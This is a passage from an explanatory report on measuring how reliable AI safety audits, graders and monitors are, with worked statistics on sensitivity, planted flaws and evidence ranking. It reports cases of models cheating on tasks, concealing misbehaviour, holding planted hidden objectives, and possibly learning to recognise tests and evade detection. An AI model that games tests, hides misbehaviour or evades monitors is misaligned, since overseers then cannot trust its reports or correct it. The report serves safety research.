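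likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the probability of a serious flaw is 10% before the audit (odds of 1 to 9), and the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If its sensitivity is 60%, it raises no alarm on 40% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones. A result with no alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.047, which is a probability of 4.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other sensitivities, and for an audit that does raise an alarm, where the ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate.

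| Audit's sensitivity | Ratio for a clean result | Probability of a flaw after a clean result | Probability of a flaw after an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 67% |

A clean result from an audit with a sensitivity of 20% supports almost no claim about safety, because four in five flawed models would also pass. An alarm from the same audit still triples the probability of a flaw, so a weak audit can be worth running for what it might find.

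The 10% is a judgement, and readers will disagree about it. If the tester reports the likelihood ratio, readers can apply it to their own starting probability. With a sensitivity of 60%, a reader who began at 30% ends at 15%, and one who began at 1% ends at 0.4%.

### Why repeating an audit adds little

Five clean results from independent audits with 60% sensitivity would reduce the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.15%. Repeats of the same audit would reduce it by less because their errors are correlated, just as graders with correlated errors add little to one another.

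Suppose the audit detects 60% of flaws because it can never find a third of them and finds the other two thirds 90% of the time. Suppose also that its false alarms come from fixed features of a model, so a sound model that passes once will always pass. The first clean result lowers the probability that the model is flawed to 4.5%, and the second lowers it to 3.8%. Further clean results leave it there, because the remaining probability comes almost entirely from flaws the audit can't find.

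Using a different kind of audit helps more than repeating the same one. If a second kind catches half of the flaws that the first always misses, again with a 5% false-alarm rate, one clean result from it lowers the probability of a flaw from 3.8% to 2.0%. The strength of evidence from a series of clean audits therefore depends largely on how much their blind spots overlap. Ten runs with different random seeds but the same auditor model and list of concerns provide little more evidence than one audit.

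### Measuring an audit's sensitivity with planted flaws

Auditors can't measure sensitivity on ordinary models because nobody knows which of them have serious flaws. Researchers therefore train a copy of a model to have a specific hidden flaw, confirm that the flaw is there, and give the copy to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The share of planted flaws that the auditors identify is the estimated sensitivity. The auditors also receive copies without a planted flaw, mixed in with the others, and the share of these that they report as flawed gives the false-alarm rate.

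In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. If we treat that as a detection rate of 75%, the 95% interval is roughly 30% to 95%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because all four teams examined the same flaw in the same model. The result shows that skilled people can find such a flaw, but it is weak evidence of how often they would find others.

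A larger exercise might involve 20 flawed copies, each with a different flaw, and 20 sound ones. If the auditors identify 12 of the flaws and wrongly accuse one sound copy, the sensitivity is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, as in the earlier example. Both estimates have wide intervals, 39% to 78% for the sensitivity and 1% to 24% for the false-alarm rate. Uncertainty about the sensitivity leaves the probability of a flaw after a clean audit anywhere between 2.5% and 6.7%. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate hardly affects that probability, but it leaves the probability of a flaw after an alarm anywhere between 22% and 88%. The developer therefore needs enough sound copies in the exercise to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

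How far the 60% applies to flaws that arise by accident in training is harder to judge. There are several reasons to expect a lower figure:

- Researchers plant flaws that they can describe in a sentence, and auditors look for flaws of that sort. A natural flaw may be a mixture of habits that nobody has thought of as one thing.
- A short burst of extra training on one tendency may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed gradually.
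- Auditors who know that some of the copies are flawed will search for longer than those who expect to find nothing.
- A developer has usually fixed the problems that earlier audits found, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately those the audit misses.

The error could also go the other way, because researchers can plant flaws that are deliberately hard to find, while some natural flaws are obvious. A tester can estimate a range for the difference in detection rates, as with the transfer ratio. If the audit catches natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, its sensitivity to them is 30%, and a clean result leaves a 7.6% probability of a flaw instead of 4.5%.

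### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

Assessors have rarely measured how well their tests detect the flaws that matter most, models increasingly recognise tests, and developers train away whatever the tests reveal. A sceptic could therefore argue that a clean assessment might have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so provide almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol addresses part of this. The model cheated on tasks, and incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR is reassured that OpenAI detected and reported these problems, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credits OpenAI with extensively monitoring internal use and with not training against the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), since such training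 would pressure the model to hide its intentions.

Each overt problem a developer catches is evidence that its checks have some sensitivity, but the evidence is strongest for similar problems. Catching a model that cheats openly is weaker evidence that the checks would catch one that misbehaves rarely and carefully. METR infers the second from the first, and this is the weakest part of its case.

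METR also recognises that the argument may not hold for later models. If those models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result would still count in a later model's favour, but much less than before. For example, if the checks have a sensitivity of 60% on today's model but only 20% on a later model that is better at recognising them, the same clean result leaves a probability of 8.6% instead of 4.5%. METR adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has fewer undesirable tendencies or has learned to evade detection, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

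Developers can also answer the sceptic with evidence from use. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August 2026, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the activity afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people.

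This is better evidence in one respect, because it concerns what the agents did at work and doesn't have to be generalised from a test. The first step in the chain is still missing, because one in 47,000 is a flagged rate (about 21,000 blocks in the month), and readers can't convert it into a rate of misbehaviour without knowing the monitor's sensitivity and precision. Sensitivity could be estimated by planting known violations in the stream of decisions and counting how many are blocked, and precision by having people read a random sample of the blocked actions.

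### A time horizon that depends on the scoring rule

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, estimates a model's capability rather than its safety, but developers and outside assessors use it in safety arguments. It is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model exploited a fault in the test or broke the task's rules. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

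| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Under the standard method, sampling error allows the true figure to be about 3.5 times the estimate. Changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would have a good idea of the sampling error and no idea of the larger uncertainty. (Leaving the attempts out has the widest interval of all, because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that determine the estimate.)

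The rules answer different questions, so it would be a mistake to give each a one-in-three chance and simulate a combined interval. Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model completed the task as intended. Counting them as successes measures how often it got a passing result by any means, which matters only if similar loopholes exist where people use the model. A safety argument about capability usually needs a third quantity, how often the model could have succeeded without cheating. The standard method of counting cheats as failures probably underestimates this, because a model that cheated on a task may have been able to complete it without cheating.

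The third quantity, the probability that an honest attempt would have succeeded, is a fact with an uncertain value, so it belongs in a simulation, unlike the choice of rule. In each round, the tester would draw one value of this probability for all the cheating attempts, then use it to decide the outcome of each. Rerunning those tasks with the loopholes closed would be better. Either way, cheating that METR didn't detect would still count as success, so the result also depends on how sensitive its cheating checks are.

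METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgment is reasonable, but the time horizon contributes little to it. OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied some of the evidence and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the approval did not change its conclusions.

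Such estimates can be imprecise even without cheating. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ends. A reader can't tell from these figures alone whether progress has sped up or the estimate happened to come out high.

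### An index that a developer's own models rate

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, called "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

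Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company's own models made the ratings. Each rating is therefore a label from a grader related to the system whose work it judges.

Constant grader error can't explain the rise. In February, nearly all the work was below AL4, and the models rated less than 1% of it as AL4, so their false-positive rate was at most about 1%. If that rate was the same in August, when the models rated 26% of the work as AL4, the true share was at least (26 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 25%. If the models also missed some AL4 work, the true share was higher.

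The error rates may well have changed, though. More than 90% of the work now involves AI at least as a collaborator, so much more of it probably lies just below AL4, where a rater can easily go wrong. If the models wrongly promoted 15% of the work below AL4 in August and correctly rated 90% of the work at AL4, the true share would be about 15%, not 26%. Even that would be a large increase since February. To check, people could rate a random 200 pieces of August work without seeing the models' ratings. The margin of error would be about six points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 15%. Outside evaluators could do the rating, since Anthropic plans to embed some with access to its systems and have them monitor metrics like this one.

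Even a perfectly accurate 26% would not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude's share of the work took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with most of the remaining work could raise that figure, but the time spent checking its work could lower it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real automation or its consequences, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the trend.

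METR later worked in the opposite direction, first estimating the pace of progress and then how much of it was due to AI. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The 1.35 from the simple calculation is near the bottom of that range, though the two figures measure different things.

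This estimate doesn't depend on Claude's ratings of its own work, so it is useful as separate support for the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

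Replacing the model's ratings with staff opinion wouldn't necessarily improve the index. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. Even a survey that correctly showed full automation to be far off wouldn't have ruled this out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's claim covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't extend to the more capable Claude Mythos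 Preview.

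## Ranking evidence by the quality of its source

Evidence about automated research at Anthropic includes Claude's ratings of its own work, a staff survey, and METR's reading of documents that outsiders can't see. Nobody has measured how often any of these is wrong, so the corrections used for the toothache grader don't apply to them. A source ranking is meant for cases like this, where people can't estimate a likelihood ratio for every finding. It orders pieces of evidence by how far people can trust each one for a given claim, based on reasons they can state even if they can't quantify them.

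Measured errors should be reflected in an estimate's uncertainty interval rather than in its source's rank. A sample of 300 responses already has a wide margin of error, so ranking the evidence lower because the sample is small would count the same weakness twice.

### Models from medicine and intelligence work

Medical panels that write treatment guidelines often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts evidence into four levels. High means the panel is very confident that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. In *Consensus recommendations of three-dimensional visualization for diagnosis and management of liver diseases*, low means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and very low means it probably is. Panels start with the type of study. The osteoporosis guidance in *Italian association of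 clinical endocrinologists (AME) position statement* rates consistent results from well-run randomised trials as high. Observational studies usually count as low, unless they are unusually strong and free of bias.

The panel then lowers the level for serious weaknesses. The examples in this table are invented.

| Reason to lower the level | In a drug trial | In the toothache evaluation |
|---|---|---|
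| Risk of bias | Doctors know which patients received the drug | Experts saw the grader's verdict before labelling |
| Indirectness | The patients are younger than those who will take the drug | Testers wrote the prompts, but the claim is about real users |
| Inconsistency | Similar trials disagree by more than chance | Two graders report 3% and 12% |
| Imprecision | Few patients fell ill in either group | Experts found only two harmful responses among the unflagged ones |

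GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together rather than rating single studies (*Towards new recommendations to reduce the burden of alcohol-induced hypertension*), so the same trials can provide high-quality evidence about blood pressure and low-quality evidence about survival. GRADE also separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, and weaker evidence can support a strong recommendation, according to *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*. For instance, one unconfirmed report of an overdose is enough reason to read the transcript.

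Intelligence services use a different system, the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter rating its source and a number rating its content. Valentina Dragos reproduced NATO's 2003 definitions of these ratings in a post on a research group's forum.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
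| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Analysts choose the letter and the number independently. A report from a usually reliable source that nobody can compare with anything else is B6.

An unvalidated grader should be rated F, which is for sources with no track record. An E would imply that it has often been wrong, which nobody knows. To rate information 1, the analyst has to be certain that the confirming information comes from a different source. Graders from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so agreement between two graders rarely earns better than a 2.

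The code's letter and number each have a weakness when applied to AI. A source keeps the same letter wherever it is used, but the HarmBench classifier missed under 3% of harmful responses in one study and 44% in another. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has moved away from rating sources as a whole, and its training slides (2022) describe risk of bias as a property of a result rather than of a study. The number depends partly on how well a report fits what analysts already believe, so the first report of a new kind of misbehaviour in a model with a clean record would be rated "doubtful" or "improbable", even though audits exist to find such unexpected behaviour.

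### Attempts to grade evidence about AI

Researchers often question whether AI evaluations support the claims people base on them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found this concern in about three quarters of the papers it examined from both AI ethics and AI safety. But few researchers have tried to grade the evidence. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) concludes that AI verification has no framework for classifying strength of evidence across types of system and levels of risk. It offers two hierarchies as a first attempt, one for internal validity (whether a result is sound under the test's own conditions) and one for external validity (whether it holds in real use).

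Other recent schemes are narrower. One of them, *AgentStripes* (2026), rates the maturity of AI agents and records the type of evidence behind a rating separately from the rating itself. A strong safety mechanism that appears only in an agent's documentation has evidence level E1, one that appears in its code has E2, and higher levels require running the agent. Judges can't choose the level, because it depends on where they found the supporting text. The levels are ranked but have no probabilities attached.

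*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classes evidence from E1 to E4 by how directly it concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change. A single paper can supply evidence of two classes, and the reviewer has to identify the result behind each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead grades whole audits on four levels. The lowest is typically a few weeks of testing with limited access, while the third requires years of oversight with access to the model's internals. More access lets an auditor look in more places, but the level doesn't rank the auditor's individual findings.

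*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) adapted GRADE for a review of 2,289 studies of systems that vary their effort from one input to another. It rated every claim that one family of methods outperformed another as low or very low. These ratings may be fair, because the studies chose their own baselines, but putting every comparison in the bottom two levels gives readers little help in choosing between them.

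The most detailed example is an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). When they assessed the test results, they considered whether the tests captured the relevant ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether that would carry over to deployment.

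The stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They chose not to report likelihood ratios because any numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the process made them examine it more carefully, but its outputs were not directly useful.

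*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explores a more mathematical approach, which would calculate a limit on how much confidence each kind of evidence can justify. A safety case that claimed more confidence than its evidence allowed would be unsound. Nobody has worked out how to combine the limits for different kinds of evidence, and the paper expresses doubt that the idea would work in real safety cases.

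### A procedure for ranking evidence on one claim

The following procedure combines ideas from these schemes. Nobody has tested whether the evidence it ranks highly is right more often.

1. Write down the claim, including the model, the kind of prompt and any threshold.
2. Correct each piece of evidence for errors that someone has measured, and put the remaining sampling error in an interval.
3. Ask the six questions in the table about the errors that are left.
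4. Give the evidence the level of its worst answer, from high to very low, and write the reason beside it. If nobody knows the answer to an important question, write "unknown" instead of a level.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Directness | Does the evidence concern the model, behaviour and situation in the claim? |
| Measured error rates | Has anyone checked the source against careful human labels, known answers or planted flaws? |
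| Match between validation and use | Did that check use material like this? |
| Independence | Could another piece of evidence be wrong for the same reason, and what did the developer control? |
| Openness to manipulation | Could the model under test, or anyone with a stake in the result, have influenced the verdict? |
| Reproducibility | Would a second run support the same conclusion? |

Ranking by the worst answer stops good answers on some criteria from hiding a serious flaw on another. A grader that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating its mistakes, so perfect reproducibility shouldn't raise its rank. Poor reproducibility should lower its rank, by an amount that depends on the claim. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded the same set of answers to medical questions on two different days. Some comparisons between individual answers changed, but the overall conclusions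 didn't. The grades were reproducible enough for a claim about the whole set, but less so for a claim about one answer.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a framework for scientific claims produced with AI, also includes directness and reproducibility, along with independence from the system that generated the claim. Judging independence from the developer takes some care. Cochrane asks reviewers to consider how a conflict of interest might have affected a trial's design or results, which is more useful than marking down everything a company has paid for. A tester can ask who chose the prompts, who could see the results first and who could block publication. When two pieces of evidence would probably be wrong for the same reason, the second adds little and shouldn't count as confirmation.

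For the toothache evaluation, suppose the first claim is that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of prompts like these. The second is that a user who claims to be a nurse can get the model to recommend an overdose for a child. None of the 2,000 prompts mentions a nurse, but an automated auditor claimed to be one and got the model to recommend such an overdose in three transcripts. The levels below are judgements made with the procedure, and another tester could defend different ones.

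| Evidence | Fewer than 5% of answers are harmful | A "nurse" can get an overdose for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on 300 random responses | High | No bearing |
| Validated grader, after correction | Moderate | No bearing |
| Unvalidated grader | Unknown | No bearing |
| Automated auditor's report | Very low | High, once a pharmacist has checked the transcripts |
| The model's rating of its developer's testing | Very low | Very low |

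The expert labels rank high as evidence on the first claim because they cover the right responses and the experts worked without seeing the grader's verdicts. They don't establish the claim, however, because the interval around their 3.5% estimate extends to 5.6%.

The validated grader ranks one level below the experts because its error rates were measured on a separate set of responses, a third of them harmful, and may not hold for this evaluation. It would rank as high as the experts if they had validated it by labelling a random sample of this evaluation's responses. But the correction for its errors would then depend on their labels, so agreement between the grader and the experts would be weak confirmation.

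Nobody can rank the unvalidated grader until experts label some of the responses. Its evidence is very direct because it scored all 2,000 responses, but its 8% figure could be far too high or too low.

The auditor's report ranks near the bottom as evidence of how often failures occur, because a search for failures can't show their frequency. It ranks at the top as evidence that a failure is possible, because a single real example is enough to show that, however unreliable the auditor is in general. The auditor's written summary should rank below its transcripts, for the same reason that the Admiralty code rates a source separately from its report.

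The model's rating of its developer is weak evidence for both claims. The rating concerns the quality of the testing, the developer trained the model, and nobody knows how often such ratings are right. If the model writes that no prompt mentions a child, anyone can check the prompt list, which then becomes the evidence.

### Why ranks make poor weights

A ranking doesn't produce a single harm rate. A tester who has to report one might convert the ranks into weights, for instance by counting a grader's result half as much as an expert's. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies, also uses weights, but according to an archived Cochrane handbook, these normally favor more precise results, meaning those with less random error. A large biased study can therefore dominate the result, and Cochrane warns in the same handbook that pooling invalid studies may be misleading.

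Suppose the toothache tester pools the experts' estimate of 3.5%, from 300 random responses, with the grader's raw estimate of 8%, from 2,000. Inverse-variance weighting weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. The standard errors are 1.06 and 0.61 percentage points, so the grader gets 75% of the weight and the pooled rate is 6.9%. The 95% interval, from 5.9% to 7.9%, excludes the experts' estimate.

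The next table shows the effect of reducing the grader's weight. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error, assuming a true rate of 3.5%.

| Grader's weight | Share of total weight | Pooled rate | Typical error, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 75% | 6.9% | 3.4 |
| Halved | 60% | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| Cut by 90% | 23% | 4.6% | 1.3 |
| Zero | 0% | 3.5% | 1.1 |

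Even after a 90% cut, adding the grader makes the estimate worse than using the expert labels alone. The cut also has less effect as the grader labels more responses. With 200,000 graded responses instead of 2,000, the same 90% cut gives a pooled rate of 7.9%, because the extra labels increase the grader's apparent precision without reducing its bias.

Greenland and O'Rourke made the general argument in *Biostatistics* in 2001. Even if a single score could capture a study's quality, using it as a weight would produce a biased estimate. The weighting would be justified only if it reduced variance enough to more than offset the bias. In the toothache example, the best possible weight barely satisfies that condition. Cutting the grader's weight by about 98% lowers the typical error from 1.06 points to 1.03. To find that weight, the tester would have to know the grader's bias, and could then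 subtract the bias directly.

(The weight λ in prediction-powered inference is different, because it multiplies a gap between two grader rates that averages zero.)

In 1994 Greenland called quality scoring a form of "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity", in a passage quoted in *Investigating and dealing with bias*. Later tests supported his doubts. *Quality of studies included* describes a 1999 comparison by Jüni and colleagues in which total quality scores had no significant association with the effects the trials reported. In another analysis, of 276 trials, even double blinding and concealed allocation, two standard signs of a good trial, had no association with the effects. The six criteria for AI evidence could also turn out to be unrelated to the results, which is a further reason not to add them into a total score.

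Some statisticians have nevertheless set weights by type of source. Spiegelhalter and Best gave randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2, according to *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*. Their formula assumes that the analyst has already adjusted for bias or that the biases average to zero. Neither condition holds for the toothache grader. Its false alarms outnumber its misses, so its estimate is about 4.5 points too high every time.

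### Adjusting for bias instead

In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) reanalysed eight studies of anti-D, an injection given to some pregnant women to prevent them from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and doses and populations differed. Four assessors, who also wrote the paper, worked through a checklist of possible biases for each study. For the size of each bias, they marked a range that they judged twice as likely to contain the true value as not.

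The analysis shifts each study's estimate by the expected bias and widens its interval by the uncertainty about that bias. If a study reports y with variance s², and the assessors expect a bias of μ with variance σ², the simplest version is:

adjusted estimate = y − μ, with variance s² + σ²

After the adjustment, the pooled odds ratio (the odds of developing antibodies with the injection, divided by the odds without it) fell from 0.28 to 0.25. Its 95% interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56, and the variance almost tripled on the logarithmic scale used for the analysis. The evidence still strongly favoured the injection. The adjustment affected precise studies most, and it more than tripled the standard error of the largest study.

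Turner and colleagues distinguish additive biases, which don't depend on the size of the true effect, from proportional ones, which do. For additive biases, they asked assessors what effect a study would appear to show if the treatment did nothing. The equivalent for a grader is the rate of harmful responses it would report if every response were harmless. Testers can measure this by running the grader on harmless responses, and for the toothache grader it is 5%. Misses behave like a proportional bias because their number grows with the number of harmful responses.

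The Rogan-Gladen correction removes both. It lowers the grader's estimate from 8% to 3.5% and raises its standard error from 0.61 to 1.9 points. Pooling this with the experts' result gives 3.5%, with a standard error of 0.93 points, compared with 1.06 for the experts alone. The grader now has 24% of the total weight, almost the same as after the 90% cut, which gave a pooled estimate of 4.6%. Widening the grader's interval to the same extent without shifting its estimate would also have given 4.6%, so it is the shift that removes the bias.

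For an unvalidated grader, the assessors would have to guess the bias. If they put it between 0 and 8 points, centred on 4, the adjusted rate is 4% with a standard error of about 4 points, and the grader gets only 6% of the weight. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which used Turner and colleagues' method, describes the extreme case, in which assessors give an irrelevant study effectively no weight by marking a very wide range for its bias.

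The adjustment is still a matter of opinion wherever nobody has measured the bias. The four anti-D assessors' separate results agreed closely, ranging from 0.25 to 0.31, but the assessors had discussed the studies together and could have shared a mistake. Turner and colleagues also treated biases as independent across studies, and acknowledge that this probably made the final interval too narrow. The work took each assessor at least two hours per study, and the checklist took one person three hours or more. That is a lot of time for a routine evaluation, though less than labeling a few hundred responses at several minutes each.

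Supporters of quality weights reply that analysts usually don't know the size or direction of a bias, so they can't subtract it. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) instead adjusts for measured differences in the studies' methods. Researchers still use this model, for example in *Exit Meta-Analysis on the Effect of HIV on COVID-19 Mortality*. The argument has some merit when there are many studies whose errors point in different directions, because giving the worst ones less influence can reduce noise. It is much less convincing for a single grader that anyone can run again, because testing it on fifty harmless responses would be enough to show whether its false-alarm rate is nearer 5% or 25%.

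### When a human source should rank below a grader

Human evidence doesn't deserve a high rank just because people produced it. DeepMind's safety case labelled the support for one premise "expert consensus", but Barrett and colleagues checked the two cited sources and found that they supported only a weaker statement. The support for another premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, was labelled "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked example, and they found counterexamples. In one, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. Ranking the evidence for these premises by its labels would have placed both items too high.

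A grader can also be more accurate than the people labelling the same responses. In the earlier example, hurried raters caught 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. If 4% of responses were harmful, those raters would flag 6.5%. A grader that also caught 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would flag 4.6%. Testing both the raters and the grader on written examples with doses near the legal limit would reveal the difference.

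The grader should rank above a human source when it does better on a test like that, or when careful experts have validated it on similar material and nobody has checked the human source. The second situation is common. The raters may lack the expertise to apply the rubric, or may have seen the grader's verdict first. Barrett and colleagues list automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's output among the ways human oversight fails. A person clearing hundreds of alerts a day may be subject to all four. A validated grader should also rank above a specialist who tries a model for an afternoon and reports that it "seems safe", since that report includes no sample or error rate.

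This ordering still depends on good human judgement. The grader ranks above the hurried rater only because someone has checked it against more careful labels or known answers, so a tester who has neither can't justify putting the grader first.

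## Deciding, escalating to people and reporting

Three in five flags from the toothache grader are wrong. This is a serious problem for a tester who must show that overdose advice is rare, but it hardly affects one who just wants some examples of that advice to study.

### What each use demands of a grader

The table lists four common uses in order of difficulty, with the toothache grader as the example. That grader had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 300 separate responses.

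| Use | What the tester needs to know | Is the toothache grader ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for problems | Enough flags are real to repay the reading | Yes: 64 of 160 flags are real, against about 6 in a random 160 |
| Tracking one model over time | Error rates stay the same between runs | For large changes, if the grader and prompts stay fixed |
| Comparing models | Error rates for each model separately | No, until experts label responses from both |
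| Showing that harm is below a threshold | Error rates precise enough to put the whole interval below it | No: the corrected interval reaches 7.2% |

A tester running a search isn't claiming anything about what the grader missed, so they can start with an unvalidated grader and judge it by the first few dozen items it flags.

Tracking changes in a model's rate of harmful responses requires the grader's error rates to be stable, but not necessarily small. With two independent runs of 2,000 prompts, the reported rate has to move by about 1.7 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This corresponds to a true change of 2 points, so a model that responds harmfully to 3.5% of prompts would have to do so less than half as often before the tester could be confident that it had improved.

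A new release usually belongs in the third row, even when the developer considers it an improved version of the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. The grader's error rates may have changed along with the model.

Threshold claims are the hardest to support, and replacing the grader with people doesn't always help. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risk from a Claude Mythos model, criticizes the use of feedback from only three experts on chemical weapons. Even if all three had agreed, the 95% confidence bound would mean that up to 63% of such experts could hold the opposite view. The review recommends consulting more experts but warns that slow expert evaluations may become impractical as models improve.

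### When a person has to read the response

For a single response, the decision depends on q, the probability that it is harmful, and on three costs. Letting a harmful response through costs M, rejecting a harmless one costs F, and having an expert read it costs R. If the expert is always right, the expected costs are:

- Accept it unread: q × M
- Reject it unread: (1 − q) × F
- Have an expert read it: R

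Reading an answer is the cheapest option when q, the probability that it is harmful, lies between R/M and 1 − R/F. Suppose a pharmacist's reading costs £4 (R), a miss £400 (M) and a wrongly rejected answer £20 (F). The pharmacist should then read any answer with a probability of harm between 1% and 80%. A flagged toothache response has a 40% chance of being harmful, so the pharmacist should read it. An unflagged one has about a 0.4% chance, so accepting it unread costs about £1.60 on average, less than the £4 for reading it.

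The answer depends on the costs. If a miss costs £2,000, the lower limit falls to 0.2% and the pharmacist should read everything. If rejecting a good answer costs only £5, it's cheaper to reject every flagged response unread. These amounts are invented, and nobody can price an overdose precisely, but only the ratios between the costs matter. A team that can't agree on a price may still agree that preventing one miss is worth a hundred readings.

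The probability has to come from human labels. The grader's own stated confidence is a poor substitute, as Said and Sani's overconfident grader showed.

For some tasks, the grader's verdict is so uninformative that people should judge every case. On Anthropic's benchmark of safety research proposals, for example, the tested model scored 60%. With only 92 pairs, its true score could be anywhere from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 70%. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimates that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time.

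### Reading the flags and sampling the rest

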